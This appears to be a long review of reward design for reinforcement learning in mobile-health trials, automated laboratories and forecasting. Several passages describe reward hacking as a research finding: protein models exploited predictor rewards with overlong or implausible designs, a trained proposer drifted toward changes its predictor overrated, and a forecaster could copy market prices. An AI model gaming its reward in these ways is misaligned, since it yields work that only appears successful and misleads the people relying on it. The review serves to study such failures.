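The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, analysed 72 of them because an engineering fault had spoiled the other seven patients' data. The algorithm updated a single policy every Sunday morning, using everyone's pooled data. It was more likely to send a prompt in states where it estimated a higher probability that prompting would help.

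The researchers then tested whether the algorithm had learned a real effect. A few good brushings after prompts can make prompts look effective by chance, and the algorithm then sends more of them. The researchers modelled each participant's behaviour and simulated the whole trial 500 times, with prompts that had no benefit in a chosen state. If the estimate from the real trial was far from the simulated estimates, luck was an unlikely explanation.

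They did this for 16 states and highlighted three. In the first, people had been brushing badly (about 28 seconds), had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm learned that evening prompts helped them, and the check supported this. The check also supported the finding that morning prompts did not help people who were brushing for about 100 seconds and had opened the app. In the third state, with poor brushing and more frequent prompts, morning prompts also appeared to help, but the simulations without any real benefit produced much the same pattern.

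An algorithm can learn something real without improving anyone's teeth, and even the gains in brushing may be small. In simulations based on the trial data, pooling everyone's data led to an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when the algorithm learned separately for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds matters little for dental health. Both averages are far below the recommended two minutes.

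The trial is also weak evidence about the penalty terms. Recent prompting was about 45 per cent or lower in roughly three-quarters of the data, so if the researchers kept the planned thresholds of 50 and 80 per cent, another prompt would have been penalised at most about a quarter of the time.

Trella and colleagues left the effect on brushing to a separate, prespecified analysis, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. That analysis will not establish the effect on dental disease, because the trial's primary aim concerns the brushing score that follows each prompt, according to Veeva's *micro randomized trial to optimize digital oral health behavior change interventions*. What appears to be the next trial, also led by Vivek Shetty of the Oralytics team (Syfrah, 2025), has a control group but again measures brushing. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change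 Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027.

### Rewards that the app has to infer

HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity to a user. No sensor can measure whether that user is forming an exercise habit, whereas a toothbrush can measure brushing directly. HeartSteps has also faced the problem of excessive prompting. Its earlier algorithm included a term for delayed effects that depended on how many suggestions a user had recently received. The Oralytics reward-design paper points out that this term ignored how the user was doing, so it treated active and inactive people alike.

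Gao and colleagues use HeartSteps as the example in their work on active measuring, with the user's commitment to being active as the reward. Only a survey measures this commitment directly, but both surveys and the app's suggestions can put users off. On days without a survey, the algorithm uses the expected value of the reward, given what the app has observed.

Suppose commitment is either high (worth 1) or low (worth 0), and the two are equally likely at first. Highly committed people take an unprompted walk on 60 per cent of days, and the others on 20 per cent. After a day with a walk, the probability of high commitment is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so the algorithm records a reward of 0.75. After a day without one, it records 0.33. The actual method does this with many possible histories of the user's commitment, giving more weight to those that fit the observations.

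This lets the algorithm learn every day without asking users anything, and averaging over the possibilities removes some noise. Like the surrogate index, the method relies on a model of how intermediate measurements relate to the outcome. If a user starts walking to work because their car has broken down, their estimated commitment rises and the algorithm wrongly credits its recent suggestions. An occasional survey corrects the estimate.

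Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated users based on 42 HeartSteps participants. Surveying users every day worked best when the surveys did no harm. When they did some harm, the best policy was to choose when to ask or never to ask, depending on how harmful the surveys were and how much the right suggestion varied with the user's commitment.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) deals with a longer delay. The reward is a weekly survey score for how a person feels about being active, since people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up. The algorithm makes two decisions a day from Monday to Saturday, so 12 decisions share one score. Some weeks the user doesn't answer the survey. The algorithm fills these gaps with expected values as well.

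Their results come entirely from simulation, and the trial itself, ADAPT, was not due to start until autumn 2026. The researchers modelled 28 participants from an earlier study and ran 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people over 36 weeks. The standard algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Potential-based shaping did not help, because the algorithm still received only one number a week. The only version to beat random sending also split the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, using intermediate measurements such as step counts, much as RUDDER does. Its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had large effects.

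These results are sobering given that the same expert-drawn diagram of causes and effects guided the design of both the simulator and the algorithm. Real users are likely to fit the algorithm's assumptions less well than the simulated ones did.

### Paying for app openings

In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward is much further from the goal. The trial tests whether well-timed notifications help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant's phone detects that they have arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant, the algorithm decides whether to send a notification. Its reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

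In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose app opening because people use the app to look up lower-salt foods and because there was no good alternative. No sensor detects what someone orders. Asking people each time would burden them and leave many gaps, and their answers might be unreliable. Laboratory tests could not measure the effect of a single reminder.

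The reward can overstate or understate how well someone is limiting salt. The algorithm receives a 1 if a person taps the notification, glances at the app and buys their usual soup, but a 0 if a person who has already learned to choose a lower-salt soup buys it without opening the app. Notifications also prompt people to open the app, so they can raise the reward without affecting what people eat.

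Gonzalez and colleagues recognise that the proxy gets worse if the programme succeeds, because people with new habits need the app less. The algorithm may then send fewer reminders than it should. They accepted this because fewer reminders are also less annoying, and plan to study afterwards how well the proxy worked. Their reasoning is sensible for limiting notifications, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones reduce salt intake.

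The algorithm also has little data to learn from. Participants visit a shop or restaurant two to four times a week, which gives roughly 17 to 35 yes-or-no rewards per person before the first update at two months. The second and last update comes at four months.

The main trial has 200 patients in each arm, according to *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*, a 2026 interview study. Its sodium results do not seem to have been published yet. *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*, the 2020 pilot of an earlier version, found that sodium intake fell more in the app group than in the control group when estimated from both single urine samples and a food questionnaire. The groups did not differ significantly in blood pressure or in sodium from 24-hour urine collection, which is usually considered a more reliable measure. Since even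 direct measures of salt intake disagree, researchers can learn very little about it from app openings.

### Whether learning beats ordinary messages

To find out whether a learning programme changes behaviour, researchers need to compare its users with people who don't receive it. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) report the REINFORCE trial, which randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar to daily personalised texts or no texts for six months. Everyone kept their pills in electronic bottles that recorded each opening. The algorithm learned from these records which features to include in the texts, such as a positive or negative tone, a reminder of the patient's recent pill-taking or a mention of loved ones.

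Patients who got the texts took their medication 74.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.7 per cent in the control group. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start widened the gap from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1) and made it statistically significant. The interval calculated from the unadjusted averages runs from about −9 to 22, so the result is promising but its significance depends on the adjustment.

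The control group received no texts, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the algorithm's learning from the benefit of reminders. The algorithm's model explained more of the variation in pill-taking as the trial went on, and Lauffenburger and colleagues conclude from this that it learned to send more effective messages. Better predictions don't establish this, because an algorithm could learn to predict who takes their pills without changing anyone's behaviour.

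*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger trial, called PEARL, that made the missing comparison. It enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers in four groups. One group received no study messages, and the others received messages with random themes and times, messages based on a questionnaire, or messages chosen by a learning algorithm. The table shows how many more daily steps the learning group gained than each of the others.

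| Comparison group | After one month | After two months (primary outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | Not statistically significant |
| Messages based on a questionnaire | 238 | Not statistically significant |

The learning algorithm had an early advantage over random messages, but the trial did not establish that it lasted. The remaining difference from no messages is about two minutes of walking a day. The researchers registered the trial only afterwards, so no earlier public record shows which outcomes they planned to measure. But selective reporting seems unlikely to explain the main result, because the one-month figures would have made the algorithm look better.

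The analysis included only 7,711 of the people who enrolled. One condition for inclusion was wearing the tracker regularly, and if the messages affected who kept wearing it, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

PEARL's reward also differs slightly from its outcome. The reward is the change in steps over the next 24 hours divided by the user's usual step count. An extra 500 steps gives a reward of 0.2 for someone who usually takes 2,500 and 0.07 for someone who usually takes 7,500, although the trial's results count both increases equally. This favours messages that work for the least active people, which may be better for public health but makes it harder to raise average steps.

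The paper is also unclear about how often the algorithm used what it had learned. The formula means that it chose messages at random 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but the explanation beside the formula implies 20 to 30 per cent. If the higher figure is right, the learning group received mostly random messages, so the trial was unlikely to show much difference between it and the random group.

### Engagement, behaviour and health

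None of these trials has shown that a learning algorithm improves a clinical outcome, but the evidence linking rewards to better health is stronger for some rewards than for others. Other trials have established that diabetes drugs lower blood sugar, so patients who take more of their pills will probably benefit, though a bottle can record an opening without anyone swallowing a pill. Brushing has a similarly well-established link with dental health, but opening an app has no such link with salt intake.

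Trials of other health apps give reason to doubt engagement as a measure of success. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review from October 2026, describes a randomised comparison of an AI-led diabetes-prevention programme with one led by human coaches. In the AI group, 63.9 per cent completed the programme, compared with 50.3 per cent of those with human coaches. Yet only 16.9 per cent of the AI group lost at least 5 per cent of their weight, compared with 20.0 per cent of the human-coached group, and the same share of each group reduced their blood sugar. If completion had been the reward, the AI programme would have scored as a clear success, although the extra engagement did not produce better health. Matching human coaches may still be valuable if the AI programme costs less.

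The same review describes a non-randomised study in which AI-personalised messages did no better than fixed ones on body mass index. *Smartphone App Using Reinforcement Learning for Obesity* (Kurisu, Yamamoto and colleagues, also 2026) tested whether such an app was feasible but had no comparison group.

A trial large enough to detect a clinical benefit is feasible. Diabetes researchers could compare messages chosen by a learning algorithm with the same number chosen at random, and measure HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Among REINFORCE participants, HbA1c had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 800 people per arm at the usual error rates, or fewer with adjustment for each person's starting level. The total of about 1,600 is many more than REINFORCE had, but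 only about an eighth of PEARL's enrolment.

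## Rewards from laboratory measurements

In a laboratory, each reward requires a separate experiment, whereas a health app collects its rewards automatically through phones, toothbrushes and pill bottles. The experiment costs money, may last a day or more, and would give a somewhat different number if repeated. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check each candidate at almost no cost.

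### What one reward costs

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals, without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper recipes for the mixture. Most recipes had to incubate for about 20 hours before a machine could measure how much protein they had made. By running hundreds in parallel, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six months, or about 160 a day. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, and testing that many recipes at the laboratory's rate would take about 1,700 years.

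Experiments in AI research can also be expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a fairly small language model, with 486 million parameters, takes 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. At the paper's price of $14.21 an hour, testing one change to the training recipe, which yields one reward, costs about $640. An ordinary reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such rewards, which would cost more than $16 million.

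Fusion research is an easier case. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the plasma (very hot, electrically charged gas) in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnets. Sensors measure the plasma thousands of times a second, so the effect of each adjustment is visible almost at once. The physics simulator was also good enough that the team could train the controller in simulation and then run it on the real machine. Nobody has a comparably reliable simulator for how tightly a new protein will bind, and simulated laboratories like Lorup's test research procedure rather than undiscovered biology.

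### The best of a hundred

Researchers usually test many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which makes noise more harmful than it looks. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 proteins once each. Their true qualities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The *assay*, the test that measures quality, adds noise with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5 (2.51 × 1.41). Half of the variance in scores is noise, so the winner's true quality averages only half its score, or about 1.8, while the true quality of the best protein in the batch averages about 2.5.

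A system that learns from these scores will reinforce whatever features the lucky winner happened to have. One remedy is to test each candidate several times and average the results. If m is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution and each candidate gets k replicates, then

winner's average score = m × √(1 + 1/k)

winner's true quality = m / √(1 + 1/k)

The table applies these formulas to a budget of 100 assays.

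| Candidates | Replicates of each | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.47 |

With up to four replicates per candidate, the top-scoring candidate is about as good as it would be without replication, because better measurement makes up for testing fewer candidates. Its score, however, is much closer to its true value, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking.

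Another remedy is a *held-out assay*, a fresh measurement that played no part in choosing the winner. A retest of the winner among 100 would score 1.77 on average, with no bias. The noise in a single retest still has a standard deviation of 1, and averaging four retests reduces this to 0.5. If researchers retest the top ten and pick the one with the best retest score, some of the bias returns.

Averaging replicates can't remove errors that they all share, such as those from a bad batch of cell extract. If half of the noise variance comes from shared errors, averaging four replicates lowers the total variance from 1 to 0.625, and no number of replicates can bring it below 0.5.

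Smith and colleagues used both remedies. They tested each recipe four times, but the replicates initially varied by more than 40 per cent of their average. Notes generated by GPT-5 included criticism of this variation, and the staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more precisely. Typical variation fell to 17 per cent, which cut the error in a four-replicate average from about 20 to 8.5 per cent.

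The researchers then retested promising recipes in larger wells and in tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The recipe that made the cheapest protein in tubes yielded 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the small wells used for screening, the lowest of the six finalists. The finalist with the highest yield in the small wells ranked fifth in tubes. Among the finalists, the screening score was a poor surrogate for the yield in tubes, though six hand-picked recipes are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

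### Training protein models on binding measurements

The most direct design uses the measurement itself as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models* (Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to a protein language model, a network that generates proteins one amino acid at a time. The team wanted a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a receptor involved in several cancers. They measured binding by the *dissociation constant*, the concentration at which a protein occupies half of the receptors, so lower numbers mean tighter binding. EGF, the receptor's natural partner, had a measured dissociation constant of 47.4 nanomolar.

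The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 relatives of EGF and tested six of its designs. Three bound, the best at 44.4 nanomolar. They then trained the model on these results and measurements from a public design competition. In the next batch, 9 of 21 designs bound, the best at 12.3 nanomolar.

Two further attempts went badly. In one, a weak penalty let the model move too far from its starting point, and far fewer designs bound. In the other, the penalty kept the model close to a general enzyme model instead of the one fine-tuned on relatives of EGF, and the designs probably drifted away from EGF's shape. These two attempts seem to have used about 40 of the 89 proteins tested in the project. Stocco and colleagues also found that public databases often disagreed with their measurements, so the model may have been learning from conflicting rewards.

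In the final round, the team used only its own measurements. Of the 22 designs, 16 bound, and the best had an affinity of 5.5 nanomolar. It bound more tightly than m28, the strongest EGF variant previously reported, which the team tested in the same assay. Earlier researchers had found m28 by screening a library of about 12 million variants.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the large improvement in binding came from reinforcement learning. The final round also used new computer filters, which the researchers had chosen because they separated binders from non-binders in earlier rounds. The researchers did not test designs from the original model that had passed the same filters. Training also hardly changed how well the model's probabilities ranked the measured proteins (a rank correlation of −0.43, compared with −0.40 before). The hit rate is weak evidence too, because the initial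 rate of 50 per cent came from only six designs, too few to show that the rate later rose. The best of 22 designs will usually beat the best of six even if the model has learned nothing, though luck alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

Other projects train on measurements that laboratories have already made. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* trained a model to prefer whichever of two proteins was measured as more stable. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* retrained a model in rounds on small batches of measurements for five proteins. For three of them, the model's probabilities matched measured activity better after every round. For the other two, the match got worse before it improved, so a laboratory that stopped after one round would have been misled.

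*Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* introduced "reinforcement learning from experimental feedback" and produced exceptionally bright versions of a fluorescent protein. Despite the method's name, its reward can come from a predictor of protein function, according to the project's code page, RomeroLab's *Reinforcement Learning from eXperimental Feedback (RLXF)*. In that case, the experiments affect the model only through the predictor, and the predictor's errors become part of the reward.

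Reinforcement learning may also be a poor choice when measurements are scarce. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* studied projects with only hundreds of measured proteins. It found advantages in keeping the generative model fixed and using a separate predictor to guide each new design.

### Laboratories run by language models

Laboratories used algorithms to choose experiments before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which an algorithm selects an experiment, machines run it, and the algorithm updates a model of the results before selecting again. In newer laboratories, a language model often chooses the experiment. It usually learns only in context, by reading earlier results before it chooses, and its weights stay the same.

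In Smith and colleagues' study, software returned the measurements to GPT-5 as files, and the paper describes no training of the model's weights. After six rounds, the best recipe made protein at $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best previously published recipe. The $698 figure comes from the earlier publication, not from a side-by-side test.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from GPT-5. By the paper's figures, roughly five-sixths of the drop in cost per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the standard protocol fixed both amounts. GPT-5's recipes still had to produce good yields from these smaller amounts. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then the staff had improved the extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best published recipe. However, GPT-5 had suggested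 some of that recipe's key ingredients before seeing the paper, which is good evidence that it contributed useful chemistry.

In the project's first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded each design before the experiment. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without grading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap between judgement and results in microscopy, where models that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

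The table shows how several systems use measurements and whether they change the model's weights.

| Work | Source of feedback | How it affects later choices | Weights trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues | New binding assays | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| *WeightLoop* (2026) | Existing public data, released step by step | Programs calculate and check weight updates | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | New yield measurements | GPT-5 reads the results | No |
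| *LabApprentice* (2026) | Instrument readings after each step | The system saves and revises robot programs | No |
| *LabEvolver* (2026) | Records of laboratory runs | The system saves skills, strategies and safety lessons | No |

*WeightLoop* is the closest of these to a laboratory run by a language model that learns by updating its weights. Given identical feedback, its updates produced errors 5 to 19 per cent lower than those of a standard training algorithm on four scientific predictors, but it has not run a live laboratory. Saved lessons can also be general rules. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a drug-discovery system that turned five rounds of laboratory results into a reusable rule for designing peptides (short proteins).

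### A predictor in place of the experiment

Computers can produce far more designs than a laboratory can test. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, 211 went to the laboratory, and 17 of these (8 per cent) met a preset standard for binding. A predictor that takes little compute is useful for this kind of filtering, but training a model to score well on a predictor is riskier, because the model may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

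Stocco and colleagues saw this in computer experiments that used predictors as rewards. When they rewarded a model only for matching the predicted shape of a known enzyme, it made longer and longer proteins, which scored well but were unlikely to work. In another test, they rewarded it when a classifier assigned its proteins to a rare enzyme family. The share assigned to that family rose from about 10 to 60 per cent in two rounds, while the predicted structures became less plausible. Once the researchers noticed these problems, they fixed both by adding terms for length and structure to the reward.

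Lin and colleagues used a predictor to avoid spending $16 million on AI experiments. Their system has three language models. Qwen3.8-27B proposes a change to how a model learns. GPT-6 Sol acts as a *research world model*, which uses the results of past experiments to predict how much the change would help. GPT-6 Astra turns selected proposals into code for real training runs. The prediction serves as the reward for training Qwen, the only one of the three models whose weights change.

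The next table shows the results when the researchers actually ran proposals on tasks kept out of training. The tasks involved models that generate text one token at a time. Gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte, measure how much better the resulting model predicts text.

| Source of proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on 300 past experiments | −12.2 | 72% |
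| Qwen, reading 300 past experiments | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reading 300 past experiments | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen, trained on predicted rewards | 17.1 | 39% |

With only 300 experiments, giving a model the results to read worked much better than fine-tuning it on them, which supports the in-context approach of most language-model laboratories. Training on predicted rewards did better still and used only 200 real runs, about one for every 120 proposals the predictor scored. But the trained model beat GPT-6 Sol, when GPT-6 Sol was given past results, in only 52 per cent of the research situations tested, so its higher average must come from some large wins.

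The predictor stayed useful only because the researchers kept correcting it. At three points in training, they ran some of its highest-rated proposals and added the real results to its records. In a version without these corrections, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72 per cent early in training to 37 per cent by step 128, which is worse than chance. With corrections, including a fourth after step 96, accuracy was still 61 per cent.

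Accuracy fell below chance because training steered Qwen towards proposals that the predictor overrated. For example, the uncorrected predictor rated a change to one model's optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights) as helpful, but a real run showed that it did harm. This change went from 30 to 79 per cent of Qwen's proposals for that group of models. In the corrected version, one set of real results brought that share down to 8 per cent.

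This is the best-of-100 problem with a predictor's errors in place of assay noise. The highest-rated proposals are the most likely to be overrated, so they are the most useful to test. When the researchers used the same number of real runs on randomly chosen proposals, the average gain was 10.8 instead of 17.1.

The method depends on correcting the predictor before it becomes badly inaccurate. A training run takes hours or days, so Lin and colleagues could correct their predictor several times. A predictor of two-year survival would get its first correction only after two years, and by then a system could have trained for a long time on wrong predictions.

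### Feedback that explains a failure

Credit assignment is easier when software can identify the choices that caused a failure. Jha, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) show this in *CDRL* with theories about neutrinos. The standard theory of particle physics predicts that neutrinos have no mass, but experiments have found that they have some. Physicists propose extra particles and symmetries to explain this mass, and the spaces the researchers studied contain more than 10²⁶ possible combinations of them.

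The system builds a theory one choice at a time. A program then derives the theory's equations and fits them to existing neutrino measurements. The reward is higher for a closer fit and for fewer adjustable numbers. This evaluation needs no new laboratory work, but it takes about 98 per cent of the running time, so avoiding useless candidates saves a lot of time.

When a theory fails, the system looks for a *certificate*, a logical explanation that identifies the choices responsible. For example, if the equations cannot produce a physically possible set of masses, the system removes the part of the theory that assigns a charge to each particle and checks again. If the theory still fails, no choice of charges can make it work, because charges can only remove terms from the equations. The system then excludes every theory that contains the same combination of remaining choices. With 13 particles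 and four possible charges for each, a single certificate rules out up to 4¹³, or about 67 million, theories.

An ordinary penalty would make the system less likely to propose the failed theory again, but it could still try millions of similar ones. Certificates also let the system skip duplicates. Two theories with different charges can describe the same physics, so the system needs to evaluate only one of them.

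In one group of theories, the previous best method evaluated 4 million candidates and found 1,394 that fitted the data well with few adjustable numbers. The new system evaluated 1 million and found 2,343. Jha and colleagues also tested the system without certificates, keeping the same search method and neural network. In that version, 0.03 per cent of candidates succeeded, compared with 0.19 per cent in the full system, so most of the advantage came from the certificates.

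Certificates work here because the program can prove that a whole class of theories will fail, but a laboratory rarely has such proof. Suppose an assay fails a good design 10 per cent of the time. If one failure were enough to rule out a whole type of protein, the search would permanently lose one in ten of the good types. Requiring three independent failures would reduce this to one in a thousand, but would take more assays.

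Laboratories can still record evidence of why an experiment turned out as it did. In one of GPT-5's experiments, a mistake in converting units left every well on a plate with only glucose and ribose, so none made protein. A reward of zero would have counted against every recipe on that plate, even though a record of the dispensed volumes shows that the laboratory never tested them. For this reason, *LabApprentice* uses instruments to check each step of a procedure. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly improved predictions in simulated experiments by showing a language model where its proposed equations failed to fit the data.

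### The A-Lab dispute

Even a real measurement can give the wrong reward if software misinterprets it. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. It combines computer predictions of new compounds, recipes learned from the literature, and automated analysis of the products. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

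A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compared each product's pattern with the one expected for the target compound. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds.

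Much of the disagreement concerned how the atoms were arranged. The computer predictions gave each metal its own positions in the crystal. In many real materials, two metals share the same positions more or less at random, and these materials can produce a pattern close to the predicted one. If the software checks only for the ordered arrangement, it can report a new compound when the robot has made a known one.

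If researchers had used this result as a reward, 41 of the 58 targets would have counted as successes, and the system would have learned to repeat recipes for known materials. Repeating the experiments would not have helped, because the same powder would give the same pattern and the software would misread it again. A second laboratory using the same software could make the same mistake.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes from the dispute that automated laboratories need to identify their products more reliably, check that they are new, and have the results independently replicated. A search for known materials in which the metals share positions could have flagged many of the doubtful compounds before the system counted them as successes. Outside chemists could find the problem without repeating the experiments because the diffraction data were available. If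 A-Lab had stored only a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure, they would have had to repeat them.

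## Language models rewarded by later events

In forecasting, a language model states the probability that an event will happen, a public source later reports whether it did, and a program computes a reward from the two. For example, anyone can look up the highest temperature in Dallas once the day is over. The process needs no rater, and the model can't have memorised the answer because it didn't exist when the model made its forecast. This makes forecasting a cleaner test of grounded rewards than laboratory work, where software can misread a sample and one result may cost hundreds of dollars.

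### Scoring a probability

The usual reward comes from the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is minus the score. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and a model is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. If the model answers 70 per cent, it scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 90 per cent averages 0.25, and answering 100 per cent averages 0.30. If q is the true chance and p is the model's answer, the average is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p = q. Scoring rules under which the true chance is always the single best answer are called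 *strictly proper*. A simpler reward, equal to the probability the model gave to whatever happened, is not strictly proper. Answering 70 per cent would average a reward of 0.58 and answering 100 per cent would average 0.70, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

A single result is still a noisy reward. On questions where the true chance is 70 per cent, a model that answers 60 scores only 0.01 worse on average than one that answers 70, and it scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. Telling the two apart takes about 660 independent questions at the usual error rates. A hospital might need more than a year to collect that many outcomes, but thousands of checkable events happen around the world every day.

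### FutureWorld's daily loop

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training system around this supply of events. It repeats the same steps every day:

1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and writes yes-or-no questions about them. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or hard to check. From roughly 2,000 questions, the system picks 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects.
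2. At 8 pm, the model being trained receives the questions, which should all have answers by the next day. It makes four attempts at each, searches the web at least once per attempt and ends with a probability. The system stores the forecast along with the searches behind it.
3. At 8.30 pm the next day, programs written for the different websites look up the answers and fill in the missing rewards.
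4. The training procedure compares the four attempts at each question and makes the better ones more likely. This changes how the model searches as well as how it turns evidence into a probability.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested the untrained models and the versions saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and Brier scores improved. The models also became better *calibrated*, meaning that events they rated 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time.

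Some of this improvement may come from learning how often the answer is yes. One of the system's example questions is whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a two-degree range, and the answer to such questions is usually no. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, shows how much this knowledge can raise a score. On its scale, answering 50 per cent every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8 per cent, the share of yes answers in an earlier tournament, scores 22.3 without any research.

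FutureWorld's models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they were not trained on and where a habit of answering no would not help much. But that test ran for only five days, with at most 50 questions a day. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4's score ranged from 22 to 47 out of 100 over four days in early May, so small differences between models mean little.

The models could also look up odds on prediction markets, which Han and colleagues did not block. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely traders think the event is. A model could earn a good reward by finding that price and repeating it. The reward would still be grounded in the event's outcome, but the model would have learned to copy human prejudgement.

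### The answers that arrive too late

Over five days, an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because some websites had not yet published the result and some events were late or cancelled. The system discards these questions, leaving about 320 a day.

The losses would do little harm if they were random, but results that arrive on time can differ from those that don't. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different company will announce a deal tomorrow, and 30 companies do. News sites report all 30 announcements at once, but by the evening sources have confirmed that nothing happened at only 35 of the other 70 companies. The system keeps these 65 questions, and the answer to 30 of them is yes. The Brier score then gives the best score to a forecast of 46 per cent, although the true figure is 30 per cent, and more training would make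 the model more confident in the wrong number.

The system also favors events that resolve quickly, because it asks only about those that should resolve within a day. It then discards late answers, so the model trains less on events that tend to be delayed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they are wasting useful training data. A simple improvement would be to keep the forecasts and check again on later days. Their benchmark already waits two days instead of one, which raises the share of questions with answers.

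### Training on events that have already happened

Researchers can avoid the wait by using events that took place after the model's training data ended, because the answers are already available but the model hasn't seen them. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. A second experiment added 100,000 questions and answers that a language-model system had generated from sources such as news articles. FutureWorld would need about 11 months to collect 110,000 answered questions.

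This speed comes with a risk of *leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. A wrongly dated article can reveal the answer, and so can the choice of questions. If a market on whether something will happen before July has already settled in March, the answer is almost certainly yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also had another language model look for articles that revealed too much. During training, the model went through the questions in date order and saw each only once, because a second pass would have let it memorise what happened.

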